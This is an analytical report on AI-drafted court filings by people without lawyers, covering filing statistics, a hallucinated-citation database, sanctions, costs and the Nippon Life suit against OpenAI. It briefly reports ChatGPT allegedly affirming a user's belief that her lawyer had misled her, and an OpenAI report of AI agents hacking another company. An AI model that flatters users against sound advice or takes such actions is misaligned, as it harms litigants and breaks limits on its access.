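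James Tyminski, a defense lawyer in Ohio, described a case in which AI may have ruined a good claim. The plaintiff filed five or six very long versions of her complaint, which he thinks she wrote with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the whole case. Tyminski believes she would have recovered something if she'd had a lawyer.

### Who the new plaintiffs are

Cohen-Sasson found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had a fee waiver fell from 42.3 percent before ChatGPT to 35.9 percent afterward. If AI were mainly opening federal courts to the poor, that share should have risen. Waivers were slightly more common among plaintiffs with flagged complaints than among the others (27.3 against 24.4 percent), but the difference could be due to chance.

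Poorer plaintiffs seem to account for some of the growth in cases filed without a lawyer, though less than better-off plaintiffs, and their share of these cases has fallen. Plaintiffs without lawyers filed an average of 4,152 cases a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it. If the waiver rates apply to all of these cases, the number with waivers rose by 31 percent, from about 1,760 to 2,310, and the number without waivers rose by about 72 percent.

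Fee waivers are a rough measure of poverty, because a person can be too poor to hire a lawyer and still pay the $405 filing fee. But the pattern fits the UK survey in which people who took legal problems to a chatbot were more likely than others to have a job. Simshaw's worry about unequal gains may therefore apply among unrepresented people as well as between them and their opponents.

### The Georgetown criticism

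Georgetown Law's commentary argues that Shah and Levy blame AI for a rise that may have other causes. Shah and Levy say they can't identify a causal effect. Everyone got access to chatbots at about the same time, so there is no group without AI to compare against. But in their conclusion they call the increase "technology-driven", which goes further than their evidence.

The commentary points out that filings by people without lawyers began to grow in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. That early growth looks more like a recovery from the pandemic than the start of a new trend. In one of Shah and Levy's two data sources, which counts defendants as well as plaintiffs, the share of cases with an unrepresented party fell from 14.1 percent in 2019 to 12.5 percent in 2021, then returned to 14.1 percent in 2022. It rose to 19.9 percent by 2025.

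A better objection is that hard economic times have led more people to go to court without a lawyer before. According to Georgetown Law, their filings rose 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, during and after the Great Recession. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts described the same pattern to Law360 Pulse, but the official figures in that report show a rise of only about 13 percent from 2007 to 2013. Shah and Levy's district figures support the general point, since more than a third of districts had their highest pre-AI count between 2009 and 2013. The twenty years before ChatGPT were therefore less stable than the researchers suggest, but the recent rise is larger and has taken most states well past those earlier peaks.

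Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind on their payments. According to the commentary, people in debt get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would produce more defendants without lawyers, but in federal court the growth is among plaintiffs. Debt could still push some people to sue an employer or a lender without a lawyer, but the share with fee waivers might then be expected to rise, and it fell.

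Weaker federal enforcement is a more convincing explanation for part of the rise. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had stopped bringing new cases and lost 70 percent of its lawyers. Some people may have sued because the government no longer would. A staff attorney at Minnesota's federal court saw filings rise by about half from March 2025. Weaker enforcement can't explain the growth in fiscal year 2024, which ended four months before the administration changed.

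Immigration policy may matter too, because an increase in detentions would bring more people to court without a lawyer even if nobody used AI. Shah and Levy's list of simple cases includes petitions from immigrants in detention, and more than half of these involved someone without a lawyer even before AI. Colorado's federal court expects its civil filings to double to 7,000 in 2026, and its chief magistrate judge attributes the increase to both these petitions and AI, according to Focal News' *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026).

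Georgetown Law objects that Pangram, the AI detector, is a closed commercial product and that the accuracy test Shah and Levy cite did not use legal text. Other detectors have wrongly flagged people who write English as a second language and have missed AI text that someone had paraphrased. In Shah and Levy's study, Pangram wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. That removes much of the concern about false flags, but less of it for unrepresented people, since lawyers probably wrote most of those complaints. If Pangram misses paraphrased AI text, the 18 percent figure is too low. The rise itself is hard to dismiss, because an unchanged detector that wrongly flagged human writing would have flagged old complaints as well.

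The commentary's last major point is that people without lawyers may be doing slightly better. In Shah and Levy's data, outcomes for those whose cases ended within 180 days changed as follows.

| Outcome | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed by a judge | About 60% | 63% |
| Settled | About 20% | 23% |
| Lost | 19% | 13% |
| Won | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Georgetown Law mentions the fall in losses and the rise in settlements but leaves out the rise in dismissals. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79 to 76 percent, a small improvement that may have nothing to do with AI. The records don't include settlement amounts, so the settlements could be worth a lot or almost nothing. Still, if chatbots had led to many more hopeless cases, these results should have become clearly worse.

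The number of settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900 because so many more cases were filed, though the settlement rate changed much less. If AI is responsible for even part of this increase, several hundred more people a year are settling because of it, while a larger number are having their cases dismissed.

Shah and Levy don't appear to have published a point-by-point reply. Shah told Law360 Pulse that the results are "overwhelmingly only really consistent with a general-purpose technology", and noted that they coincide with the arrival of powerful AI models. Levy said it was unclear whether people were getting more justice, since they still very rarely win. Tashea answered that everyone now uses AI to write everything, so finding it in court papers is no surprise. He thinks nobody has yet shown that AI is causing lawsuits people wouldn't otherwise have filed.

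AI probably accounts for a good part of the rise. It explains the timing, the spread across nearly every state and the growth among plaintiffs better than debt does. The Vermont cases also show how AI can lead to more filings. Enforcement and immigration policy probably added to the growth in 2025, and we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

### What this can tell us about state courts

Shah and Levy expect AI to have a larger effect in state courts, which hear more than 90 percent of civil cases. State courts typically charge about half the federal filing fee, and most have looser rules for complaints, so if chatbots can help people file in federal court, they should help even more people file in state court.

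That is a reasonable prediction about people who want to sue, but it doesn't cover tenants and debtors who are being sued. Most of them had no lawyer even before AI, so the share without one can't rise much. Neither federal study measured whether more of them now respond on time or get better results. Federal courts also see very few such cases. Shah and Levy list only about 6,500 rent and eviction cases from 2015 to 2022.

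Researchers at Stanford have looked for AI text in four state courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that almost none of the 2022 complaints they examined in Santa Clara County, California, showed signs of AI drafting, compared with more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a similar share in San Francisco and describes the study as the first of its kind in state trial courts.

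The increase was steepest among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose from 19 percent in 2024 to 72 percent in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). About a third of lawyers' complaints had such signs. If these figures are right, most people who sue without a lawyer there now use AI to write at least part of their complaint.

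The Stanford team also found reason to distrust simpler methods. One detector flagged from 10 to 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Pangram and another detector either missed AI text or needed a lot of adjustment, perhaps because legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases. The researchers therefore collected nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations, because these almost certainly involved AI. They then estimated how many complaints looked more like these than like filings from before ChatGPT.

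This approach is more careful than either federal study's, but it may work best at finding careless AI use, since careful users leave no invented citations. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told Focal News that AI might improve complaints by people who would otherwise have little access to legal knowledge. He also worries about unreliable arguments that cite real cases.

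The figures for Santa Clara and San Francisco leave out debt collection cases, and they cover plaintiffs' complaints, not the answers that tenants like Ana file. No published study appears to have measured how many tenants or debtors now use AI to write their answers, or whether fewer lose by default than before ChatGPT. Researchers could start on the second question using court records, without having to detect AI text.

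## What filings with invented citations show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. By late November 2026 it listed 2,334 cases, and people without lawyers accounted for about 60 percent of the American ones. The database is good evidence that false citations have reached many kinds of court, but it can't show where they are most common. A mistake appears only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it, and judges in eviction, debt and small claims cases seldom issue written decisions.

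### What the database counts

According to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), Charlotin started the database in April 2025 after realizing how little data there was on legal hallucinations. He finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels the details. His coverage is best for the United States, where court information is easier to get.

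Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court discusses AI use in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation isn't normally enough, although the list includes some decisions in which the court discussed an accusation without confirming it. It is not meant to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court papers.

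Some entries depend on Charlotin's own checking. In a suit against the city of Topeka, Kansas, a federal judge warned a plaintiff who had no lawyer but didn't establish whether the brief contained hallucinations. Charlotin notes that PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, found at least two hallucinations, along with several misdescribed sources.

The database also covers misstated law. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that the database listed 2,203 cases on October 19, 2026, and that in 933 of them (42 percent) someone had cited a real source for something it doesn't support. That share seems low compared with the results of Curran and colleagues, who tested AI on everyday law and found that about 99 in 100 errors involved a real law. The figures aren't directly comparable, because they tested answers about statutes and most database entries concern case law. But the gap is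 what we'd expect if courts mostly catch the errors that a quick search can expose.

The number of cases may have started to fall. Charlotin has recorded 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. He attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools. This would be a recent change, since Liu and colleagues reported in June 2026 that such filings were still growing steadily.

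Part of the fall is probably due to a delay in finding decisions. The database grew by 729 cases, from 1,455 on May 17 to 2,184 on October 10. The quarterly figures imply that courts issued only about 610 of those decisions between the two dates, so roughly 120 must have been older ones that Charlotin added late. The figures for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way. Judges may also be writing less about a problem that no longer surprises them.

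Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he told Robert. He offers demonstrations of PelAIkan to interested readers, so he has no obvious reason to play the problem down. But his view is based on the cases courts have recorded, which could be most of the total or a tiny part of it.

### People without lawyers file most of them

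In the United States, the split of these filings between unrepresented people and lawyers has hardly changed in a year. The 2025 figures below come from Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, and the 2026 figures come from a count by Vaquill, a legal technology company. Both used the database's download file.

| Date of download | People without lawyers | Lawyers | Share without lawyers |
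|---|---|---|---|
| October 9, 2025 | 160 | 114 | 58% |
| October 12, 2026 | 885 | 587 | 60% |

Liu and colleagues, who combined Charlotin's data with their own, found that the share of cases from people without lawyers had risen every year. That share may still be rising, but only slowly. Lawyers' cases have also increased, from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

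The British pattern is similar. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) provisionally places 64 of its 100 entries in a group made up mostly of litigants in person. Another 18 involve lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Lee, a barrister, warns that these figures don't establish how often each group makes mistakes.

People without lawyers seem to be overrepresented among federal filings with invented citations. Charlotin's database has 31 entries from federal trial courts for January 13 to 26, 2026, and people without lawyers filed 18 of them, or 58 percent. By Shah and Levy's count, only about 17 percent of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025 involved someone without a lawyer. The sample from Charlotin's database is small, but even the low end of its margin of error is about 40 percent. The sample also includes a few criminal and prisoners'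 cases, which Shah and Levy left out.

Unrepresented people in federal court seem more likely than lawyers to file false citations. Differences in who gets caught probably don't explain the whole gap, because both groups appear before the same judges and usually face an opposing lawyer. The gap supports the premise that unrepresented people are less able to check what a chatbot tells them, though they may also rely on chatbots more.

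### Which courts the entries come from

That same fortnight in January produced 50 entries, 43 of them American. Sorting those by court gives the following picture.

| Court | Entries | From people without lawyers | From lawyers or prosecutors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal trial courts | 31 | 18 | 13 |
| Federal appeals courts | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| State appeals courts | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| State trial courts | 2 | 1 | 1 |

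State courts hear most American civil cases, but their trial courts supplied only 2 of the 43 entries. One was a Delaware estate dispute, and the other came from New York City's civil court. State appeals courts supplied more than four times as many, although they hear far fewer cases. The entries cover only two weeks, and Charlotin may have added more decisions from that period later, but he would have to find dozens from state trial courts for those courts to account for most of the entries.

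Most of these entries don't describe the dispute, so the parties' names are often the only clue. Two Texas appeals are between people with the same surname and are probably family cases. An Arizona appeal involves the state's child safety department. One federal suit names a townhouse complex, and two other cases involve a credit union and a company that lends against car titles. None of the 43 is clearly an eviction, a debt collector's suit or a small claim.

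The database also has a field for the area of law. Vaquill found that American lawyers' cases were most often about contract (135), tort, which covers injuries and other civil wrongs (76), civil rights (68) and employment (61). The field was blank for 63 of their cases. Vaquill gives no breakdown for people without lawyers.

In Britain, 24 of Lee's 100 entries come from Employment Tribunals and 21 from the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against many government decisions. Only 5 come from the County Court, which handles most evictions and debt claims in England and Wales, and 3 from the Family Court. Employment Tribunals publish their judgments online and county courts rarely do, which could explain much of the difference.

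### *Mata v. Avianca* and the lawyers' cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the first famous case, lawyers used ChatGPT to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. They said their limited research subscription had made it hard to find federal cases. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith and fined them.

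Eight days before the *Mata* decision, a court in Maine dismissed an unrepresented person's complaint against the mortgage company Fannie Mae in a case with two invented citations. Charlotin also lists incidents in Manchester and Western Australia in May 2023, both involving people without lawyers.

In October 2025, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, looked into which lawyers were making these mistakes. She read the orders in 114 American cases from the database and looked up the law firms responsible. Some cases involved more than one firm, so there were 129 in all, including two government offices.

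| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
| Government office | 2 | 2% |

Small firms dominate the American legal profession, as Pfefferkorn points out, so they would probably lead this table even if every lawyer were equally careless. She didn't compare the figures with the sizes of all firms that go to court. Still, most of the lawyers in these cases work in the kind of practice with the least money for research tools and the fewest colleagues to check a draft. In that respect, they resemble unrepresented litigants more than large firms do. Five of the lawyers appeared in more than one case, and courts criticized one family lawyer four times within 30 days.

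The lawyer responsible represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. The other 15 fit neither label and included bankruptcy, family and probate matters. If unrepresented people in the database are also plaintiffs more often than defendants, we will learn more from it about people who sue than about tenants and debtors who are sued.

Only 34 of the 114 cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's AI tools in 6, Claude in 5, Microsoft Copilot in 4, and Gemini and Lexis's tools in 3 each. A year later, Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of 587 cases involving lawyers, and about half of those mentioned ChatGPT. ChatGPT is also the most popular chatbot, so these counts don't show that it is less accurate than its rivals. Between 30 and 40 of the 117 cases named a product sold to lawyers, so paying for a specialized tool doesn't remove the need to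 check citations.

### A tenant's appeal in Colorado

Alim Al-Hamim rented an apartment in 2020 and later found that cat urine had stained the carpet. The property manager had it cleaned, but the smell remained. He complained for almost a year but renewed his lease, and eventually sued his landlords without a lawyer. Every rental agreement in Colorado includes a promise that the home is fit to live in, and he argued that the landlords had broken it. The trial court dismissed his case, and he appealed.

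Al-Hamim's opening brief cited eight cases that didn't exist alongside real ones. The landlords had a law firm, but their reply didn't mention the problem. The appeal judges discovered it when they tried to look up the cases, according to Lipinsky (2024) in *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC*. They ordered Al-Hamim to produce copies or explain himself. He admitted that he had used AI and hadn't inspected the brief, and he apologized. The court didn't penalize him, but it refused to let him file a corrected brief.

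The invented cases don't seem to be why he lost. Colorado's statute listed the conditions that made a home uninhabitable, such as a lack of heat, running water or working locks, and animal odors weren't among them. He could still have won by showing that the carpet seriously affected his health, but his complaint described signs of an allergic reaction only on the day he moved in. He told the appeals court that allergies had kept him out of his bedroom, but the judges could consider only what was in the complaint. A good adviser would have asked about his health before he filed.

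A real decision cited in Judge Lipinsky's opinion, *Kekllas v. Saddy*, might have helped him more than any of the eight invented ones. In that 1976 case, a local trial court on Long Island, New York, held that a smell of cat urine that forced a tenant to leave, together with leaks, rusty water and stuck windows, broke the same kind of promise. A Colorado court wouldn't have had to follow the ruling, and that tenant's home was in worse condition than his. Chatbots are unlikely to recall little-known trial court decisions like this one reliably without looking them up.

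We know about Al-Hamim's brief because he appealed, three judges checked his citations, and the court published its opinion. If he had cited the same cases to the trial judge, who dismissed his claim before trial, there might be no public record of them.

### When the other side has no lawyer either

Two Canadian entries show AI errors affecting people without lawyers. In April 2025, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims among other disputes, dealt with a case in which a woman named Simpson cited an earlier decision of the tribunal and three Supreme Court of Canada cases, none of which existed. Her argument stated the opposite of the real law, but "in a convincingly legal tone".

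Simpson's opponent was a company whose owner represented it himself. He researched the invented cases to answer them, which the tribunal called "an utter waste of his time", according to Charlotin. The tribunal asked how someone without a lawyer could respond to a convincing argument based on a case that can't be found, and ordered her to compensate the company. In a small claims court, the opponent may be as poorly equipped as the person who used the chatbot, though people who argue that courts and opponents bear the cost usually have employers and their law firms in mind.

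The other dispute reached Quebec's housing tribunal a week later. A landlord living in Mexico wanted to take back a rented home and had used ChatGPT to translate the relevant articles of Quebec's civil code. The translation completely changed their meaning, and he relied on a date before the lease ended. The tribunal rejected his request but accepted that he had sincerely believed the translation. He hadn't cited any invented cases, so a search for nonexistent citations wouldn't have found the error. If the tribunal hadn't caught it, the tenant could have lost their home because of the landlord's ChatGPT translation.

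### Why the count can't give an error rate

A false citation enters the database only after somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin or one of his contacts finds what the judge wrote.

Each step is less likely in a busy state trial court, where there may be no lawyer on either side and few rulings are written down or published. An opposing lawyer doesn't guarantee detection, since the landlords' law firm in Al-Hamim's appeal didn't report the fake citations.

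Suppose a federal court and a housing court each receive 10,000 papers in a year, and 2 percent of the papers in each court, or 200, contain an invented citation.

- In the federal court, someone notices 80 percent of them, and the judge writes about half of those in a decision that is easy to find online. The database records 40 percent, or 80 papers.
- In the housing court, someone notices 20 percent, the judge writes about a tenth of those, and half of these decisions are available to the public. The database records 1 percent, or 2 papers.

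In the database, the federal court appears to have forty times as many bad papers as the housing court, although the true numbers are equal. The database could even rank the courts in the wrong order. If 20 percent of the housing court's papers were bad, ten times the federal rate, the database would still have only 20 entries from the housing court and 80 from the federal court.

The scarcity of eviction and debt cases in the database is not evidence that tenants and debtors are safe from these errors. It isn't evidence of hidden harm either, because such cases would also be scarce if tenants and debtors rarely cited case law.

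Comparisons between lawyers and unrepresented people can also be misleading. A judge who wants to discipline a lawyer has a good reason to write a decision, but a judge may ignore a tenant's fake citation and decide the case on other grounds. If that happens often, people without lawyers account for more than 60 percent of the real total.

### Why dividing by all cases misleads

LexBlog's *What AI hallucinations in law actually are* tries to turn the count into a rate by dividing more than 955 American entries by the roughly 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023, as counted by Docket Alarm, a court records service. The result is one documented hallucination for every 41,000 cases, or about 0.002 percent. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* later repeated the calculation with a newer worldwide total but the same American figures.

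LexBlog acknowledges that the count includes only hallucinations that somebody caught. The denominator is just as much of a problem, because most of those 40 million cases could not have contained an invented citation. Many defendants never respond, many cases end before anyone makes a legal argument, and in others nobody used AI.

Suppose a court receives 100,000 cases. Someone cites a precedent in 10,000 of them and uses AI to do it in 2,000. The AI invents a citation in 400 of those 2,000, and judges discuss 10 of the 400 in writing. Those 10 recorded cases are 0.01 percent of all cases. But a person in this court who used AI to cite precedents had a 20 percent chance of filing a fake one, which is 2,000 times higher. A tenant deciding whether to trust a chatbot's citations needs to know the 20 percent figure.

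The 40 million cases aren't a full count of American litigation either, since Pew estimates that state courts alone took in more than that in 2022. The ratio therefore compares an incomplete list of errors with an incomplete list of cases, and we can't tell whether completing both lists would raise or lower it. Still, very few cases have led to a written decision about AI errors, which is a reason not to be too alarmed about courts as a whole.

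### What a random audit would involve

To find out how common false citations are in housing or small claims courts, researchers would have to sample court papers at random and check them all, whether or not anyone had complained, which Charlotin's method can't do.

- They would start from a complete list of the papers filed in each court, including those in cases that settled or ended by default. This would often require the court's cooperation, because many of these papers aren't online.
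- They would look up every cited case in Westlaw or Lexis, because CourtListener lacks too many genuine ones.
- Lawyers would read the cited cases and statutes to find misstated law, without knowing who had filed the paper or when. Two of them should grade some of the same papers, to show how often they agree.
- The same lawyers would check papers from before ChatGPT. People made citation errors then too, and a federal court in Puerto Rico was already discussing a made-up citation in 2009.
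- For each error, the researchers would record whether the opponent or the judge had noticed it.

The last item would be especially valuable because it would show what share of errors each kind of court detects. Researchers could use that share to interpret the existing database.

Software could help check whether a cited case exists, but not yet whether it supports the argument. Demir gave AI models a passage from a court opinion and several descriptions of what a cited case had decided. When none of the descriptions was correct, six general-purpose models still chose one 38 to 86 percent of the time, even though they could answer "none". An audit that relied on such a model for the second check would miss many misstatements.

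The number of papers needed is manageable. A standard formula gives the sample size for estimating a share *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95 percent confidence:

n ≈ 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

If 2 percent of filings contain an invented citation, a sample of about 750 filings would estimate that rate to within 1 percentage point. Reliably telling a court with a 2 percent rate from one with a 4 percent rate would take about 1,140 filings from each.

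The audit might find that most of these papers don't cite any cases, since forms like California's eviction answer don't ask for them. If only one paper in five cited a case, researchers would have to sample about 3,750 papers to get 750 with citations. Finding so few citations would still be important, because it would mean that invented cases are a minor problem for tenants and that researchers should look harder at wrong deadlines, fees and statutes.

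No published study appears to have audited a random sample of papers from housing or small claims courts for false citations. The nearest studies did only part of this. The Stanford team checked complaints from state trial courts for AI text, but not for false citations. The audit of default judgments in Los Angeles shows that a court will sometimes let researchers check its routine cases. A team could combine these methods with the Princeton software for looking up citations to run a first audit in one county.

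## Who pays when an error is caught, and when it is not

Judges can make people pay for filing invented citations, but they seldom fine those without a lawyer. Opponents recover only part of what they spend on answering false law, and courts recover nothing for the time they spend checking it. No AI company appears to have paid anyone for bad legal advice. When nobody notices an error, the person who relied on it usually bears the whole loss, and the court file doesn't show that the error caused it.

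### Penalties for people without lawyers

By March 2026, American courts had ordered at least 24 unrepresented people to pay money after they used AI in their litigation, according to Strom, who used Charlotin's database. More than half of those orders were issued in December 2025 or later. Nobody appears to have published a newer count. Twenty-four is only 15 percent of the American cases involving unrepresented people that the database had listed by October 2025, and the list had grown considerably by March.

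The people who do have to pay have often done more than trust a chatbot. Charlotin told Strom that a false citation is often one of many factors in a sanction, and that many of these people are "also vexatious litigants", who repeatedly bring meritless suits. Someone who makes one honest mistake probably runs a smaller risk than a reader might infer from the count.

Oscar Brownfield, a substitute teacher and wrestling coach in Oklahoma, sued the school district that had removed him. He filed a motion, written with AI's help, that cited nonexistent cases. The district's lawyers asked for $7,000 for the time they had spent on it. In March 2026, a magistrate judge fined Brownfield $500 and warned him that another offense would bring a "more severe sanction". He asked a district judge to cancel the fine, arguing that precedent entitles people without lawyers to more leniency, but the judge refused.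 According to Bloomberg Government, he had already spent $1,800 on a course about hallucinations and the ethical use of AI. His case against the district was still heading for trial.

The largest penalty in the database in March was more than $66,000. A man had sued the internet company Verisign and ICANN, which oversees domain names, over his claim to addresses such as "a.com". A federal judge in California found that he had litigated in bad faith. He had filed duplicate motions and kept citing fake cases after apologizing for earlier ones.

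Judges can also strike a document, dismiss a case, limit what someone may file or, as in Al-Hamim's appeal, refuse a corrected brief. These penalties may be worse than a fine, since a debtor whose only answer is struck could lose the case by default.

Lost credibility is harder to measure. In a British case described in the Law Gazette, a paper for solicitors, a woman said her employer had dismissed her for raising concerns about mouldy cheese. She appeared to have used ChatGPT to write her witness statement and legal arguments, adding her own details. The judge found her written arguments wordy but broadly on the point. But she was vague when she spoke, leaving him with "a strong feeling" that she didn't understand the claim she was bringing. Her problem was that her papers had raised expectations she couldn't meet in person, not that they contained false law.

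### Why lawyers face heavier penalties

Lawyers' professional rules don't bind unrepresented people, and judges are advised to weigh penalties against access to the courts. An English judge took a similar view in a case reported by Solicitor News, saying that false citations are just as much of a problem when they come from a litigant in person, but that the sanctions may differ. A lawyer who supplied or reviewed those citations could face a regulator or a charge of contempt of court.

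In one of the best-known English cases, a barrister and Haringey Law Centre relied on cases that didn't exist. The judge found that the barrister had included them without "caring whether they existed", and ordered her and the law centre to pay £2,000 each, according to BIICL's *AI fabricated citations and the legal profession*. The High Court later decided not to start contempt proceedings against her, noting that some facts were unresolved, that she was junior, and that her training and supervision might have been poor. Similar reasons support leniency towards people without a lawyer, who are inexperienced and have nobody to check their drafts. Law centres give free legal help, so the penalty took money that could have paid for advice to people who can't afford a lawyer.

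Even a small claim can lead to a contempt hearing. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Transcript of judgment re contempt M00DD215* (2026) concerns a dispute about the return of goods. After the claimant lost, her solicitors filed three documents with incorrect citations when she sought permission to appeal. One contained a line beginning "Relevance: your client was", which reads like a chatbot's note to the lawyer. The judge suspected AI use and called a hearing on the court's own initiative. He thought the solicitors had probably been negligent, but they had chosen to file the material, so "admonishment alone is insufficient", the Law Gazette reports. Their client's appeal had partly succeeded despite the errors.

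Lawyers can also lose their livelihoods. *Domstol sågade advokatens ”AI-skräp”* (Colliander, 2026) reports that a Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the state bar for possible discipline in October 2026. The court had criticized her filings as long, incoherent and marked by "AI slop". When it gave her a chance to explain, she sent in 82 pages. Strom notes that a federal prosecutor in North Carolina said he was resigning over a brief with invented quotations.

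The comparison is less clear if only money is counted. Five hundred dollars may hurt a tenant more than £2,000 hurts a law practice. People who lose because of a lawyer's mistake can also sue the lawyer, who usually has insurance, while there is no established way to recover anything lost through a chatbot's mistake.

### What opponents and courts spend

The California order gives one of the few public figures for an opponent's costs. Verisign's side asked for more than $210,000 in legal fees and was awarded about $66,000, or 31 percent, leaving roughly $144,000 unrecovered even if the man pays in full. The fees covered time spent looking up fake cases and dealing with his duplicate motions and other misconduct, so we can't tell how much the fake cases cost by themselves.

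He has appealed, and the costs continue. His 456-page opening brief consists mostly of motions he had already filed in the trial court. The judge there had criticized at least two of those motions for hallucinated citations, and the company's lawyers now have to deal with them again.

Brownfield's school district did proportionally worse. It asked for $7,000, and his fine would have covered 7 percent of that even if he had paid it to the district. Public money presumably covered the rest.

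British employers say that reviewing long AI-drafted claims adds to their legal costs, according to HRreview's *AI claims clog Employment Tribunal as HR faces cost, delays and risk*.

Judges also receive long AI-written papers. In *Hancox v Kenneth Sutherland and Others*, a 2026 ruling by Britain's Employment Appeal Tribunal, a man appealing against a decision to strike out his claim used ChatGPT to create a 300-page skeleton argument, according to Employment Cases Update's *practice and procedure*. A skeleton argument is supposed to be a short outline of the points someone will make at a hearing. At two minutes a page, one person would need ten hours to read this one. The 300 pages didn't cause him to lose his claim, because the tribunal below had already struck it out.

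Another claimant, known as CX, won £53,782.86 for discrimination and harassment, then asked the employment tribunal to reconsider the award. The four documents making the request totaled 47 pages and appeared to be AI-written. The judge found no reasonable prospect of changing the decision, the Law Gazette reports.

No court appears to have published how many hours its staff spend checking AI-assisted papers, so the size of this burden is unknown. In Britain's employment tribunals, claims against employers rose by 39 percent in a year and the backlog of individual claims rose by 55 percent, to 64,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*. Tribunal judges say AI is adding to the number and complexity of submissions. That doesn't establish that AI caused the 39 percent rise, as the headline suggests, because layoffs or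 changes in employment law can also increase claims.

Overloaded courts can shift some of the burden back to claimants. *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims* (Dino, 2026) reports that new guidance to the same tribunals in June 2026 stressed how hard it should be to get interim relief, which can keep a dismissed worker's pay going until the main hearing. A worker with no savings may badly need that money, and the guidance applies even to workers who have never used a chatbot.

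### The suit against OpenAI

One opposing party has tried to make the AI company pay. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over help that ChatGPT had allegedly given its opponent, Graciela Dela Torre.

According to Nippon Life's complaint (2026), Dela Torre had sued the company for ending her disability benefits. In January 2024 she settled, giving up all further claims, and the court closed the case for good. A year later she wanted to reopen it, but her lawyer told her she couldn't. Nippon Life alleges that she then uploaded her correspondence with him to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and that ChatGPT agreed he had. She fired her lawyers and used the chatbot to write a motion to reopen the case.

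According to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, Nippon counts 21 motions, one subpoena and eight notices and statements that she went on to file with ChatGPT's help. After the court refused to reopen the case, she started a new one, and the two suits together had more than 60 filings. Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI faces US lawsuit alleging ChatGPT practised law without licence*. If Nippon had spent the whole $300,000 responding to her filings, each would have cost it a little under $5,000 on average.

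Nippon makes three claims:

- OpenAI interfered with a contract by inducing Dela Torre to break the settlement.
- OpenAI aided an abuse of process by helping her use the courts for an improper purpose.
- OpenAI practiced law in Illinois without a license.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and doesn't practice law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). The company called ChatGPT a helpful tool that "advances access to justice" and argued that a program that predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a contract or aid an abuse.

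Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI is inconsistent when it praises the chatbot's legal work but denies that the chatbot gives legal advice. The two positions aren't necessarily contradictory, since a book of legal forms can be very useful without intending anything. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can read a user's letters and tell her that her lawyer has misled her.

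Nippon replied that the defendant is OpenAI, and that the company is responsible for its product however little the product understands. Nippon also alleges that OpenAI knew about the conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon has quoted OpenAI's report on an incident in which AI agents hacked into another company. The report described the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal. OpenAI answers that persistence isn't the same as wanting an outcome.

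The contract claim looks difficult because Nippon has to show that OpenAI knew about this particular settlement and meant to undermine it. The licensing claim depends less on intent, but Kalish points out that Nippon sued under a law written for unlicensed individuals. A later Illinois law, from 1917, bans corporations from providing legal services and seems to fit OpenAI well.

The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and the court appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's request. Even a complete victory would compensate only the insurer. Dela Torre has lost her lawyers and a great deal of time, and the insurer, her former opponent, blames its own expenses on the chatbot she used.

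Since October 29, 2025, OpenAI's terms have barred people from using ChatGPT to provide tailored legal advice, according to Nippon Life. OpenAI could cite that rule if a misled user sued. Yet researchers who tested 23 models found that newer ones gave personal legal advice more often than older ones.

### Errors nobody catches

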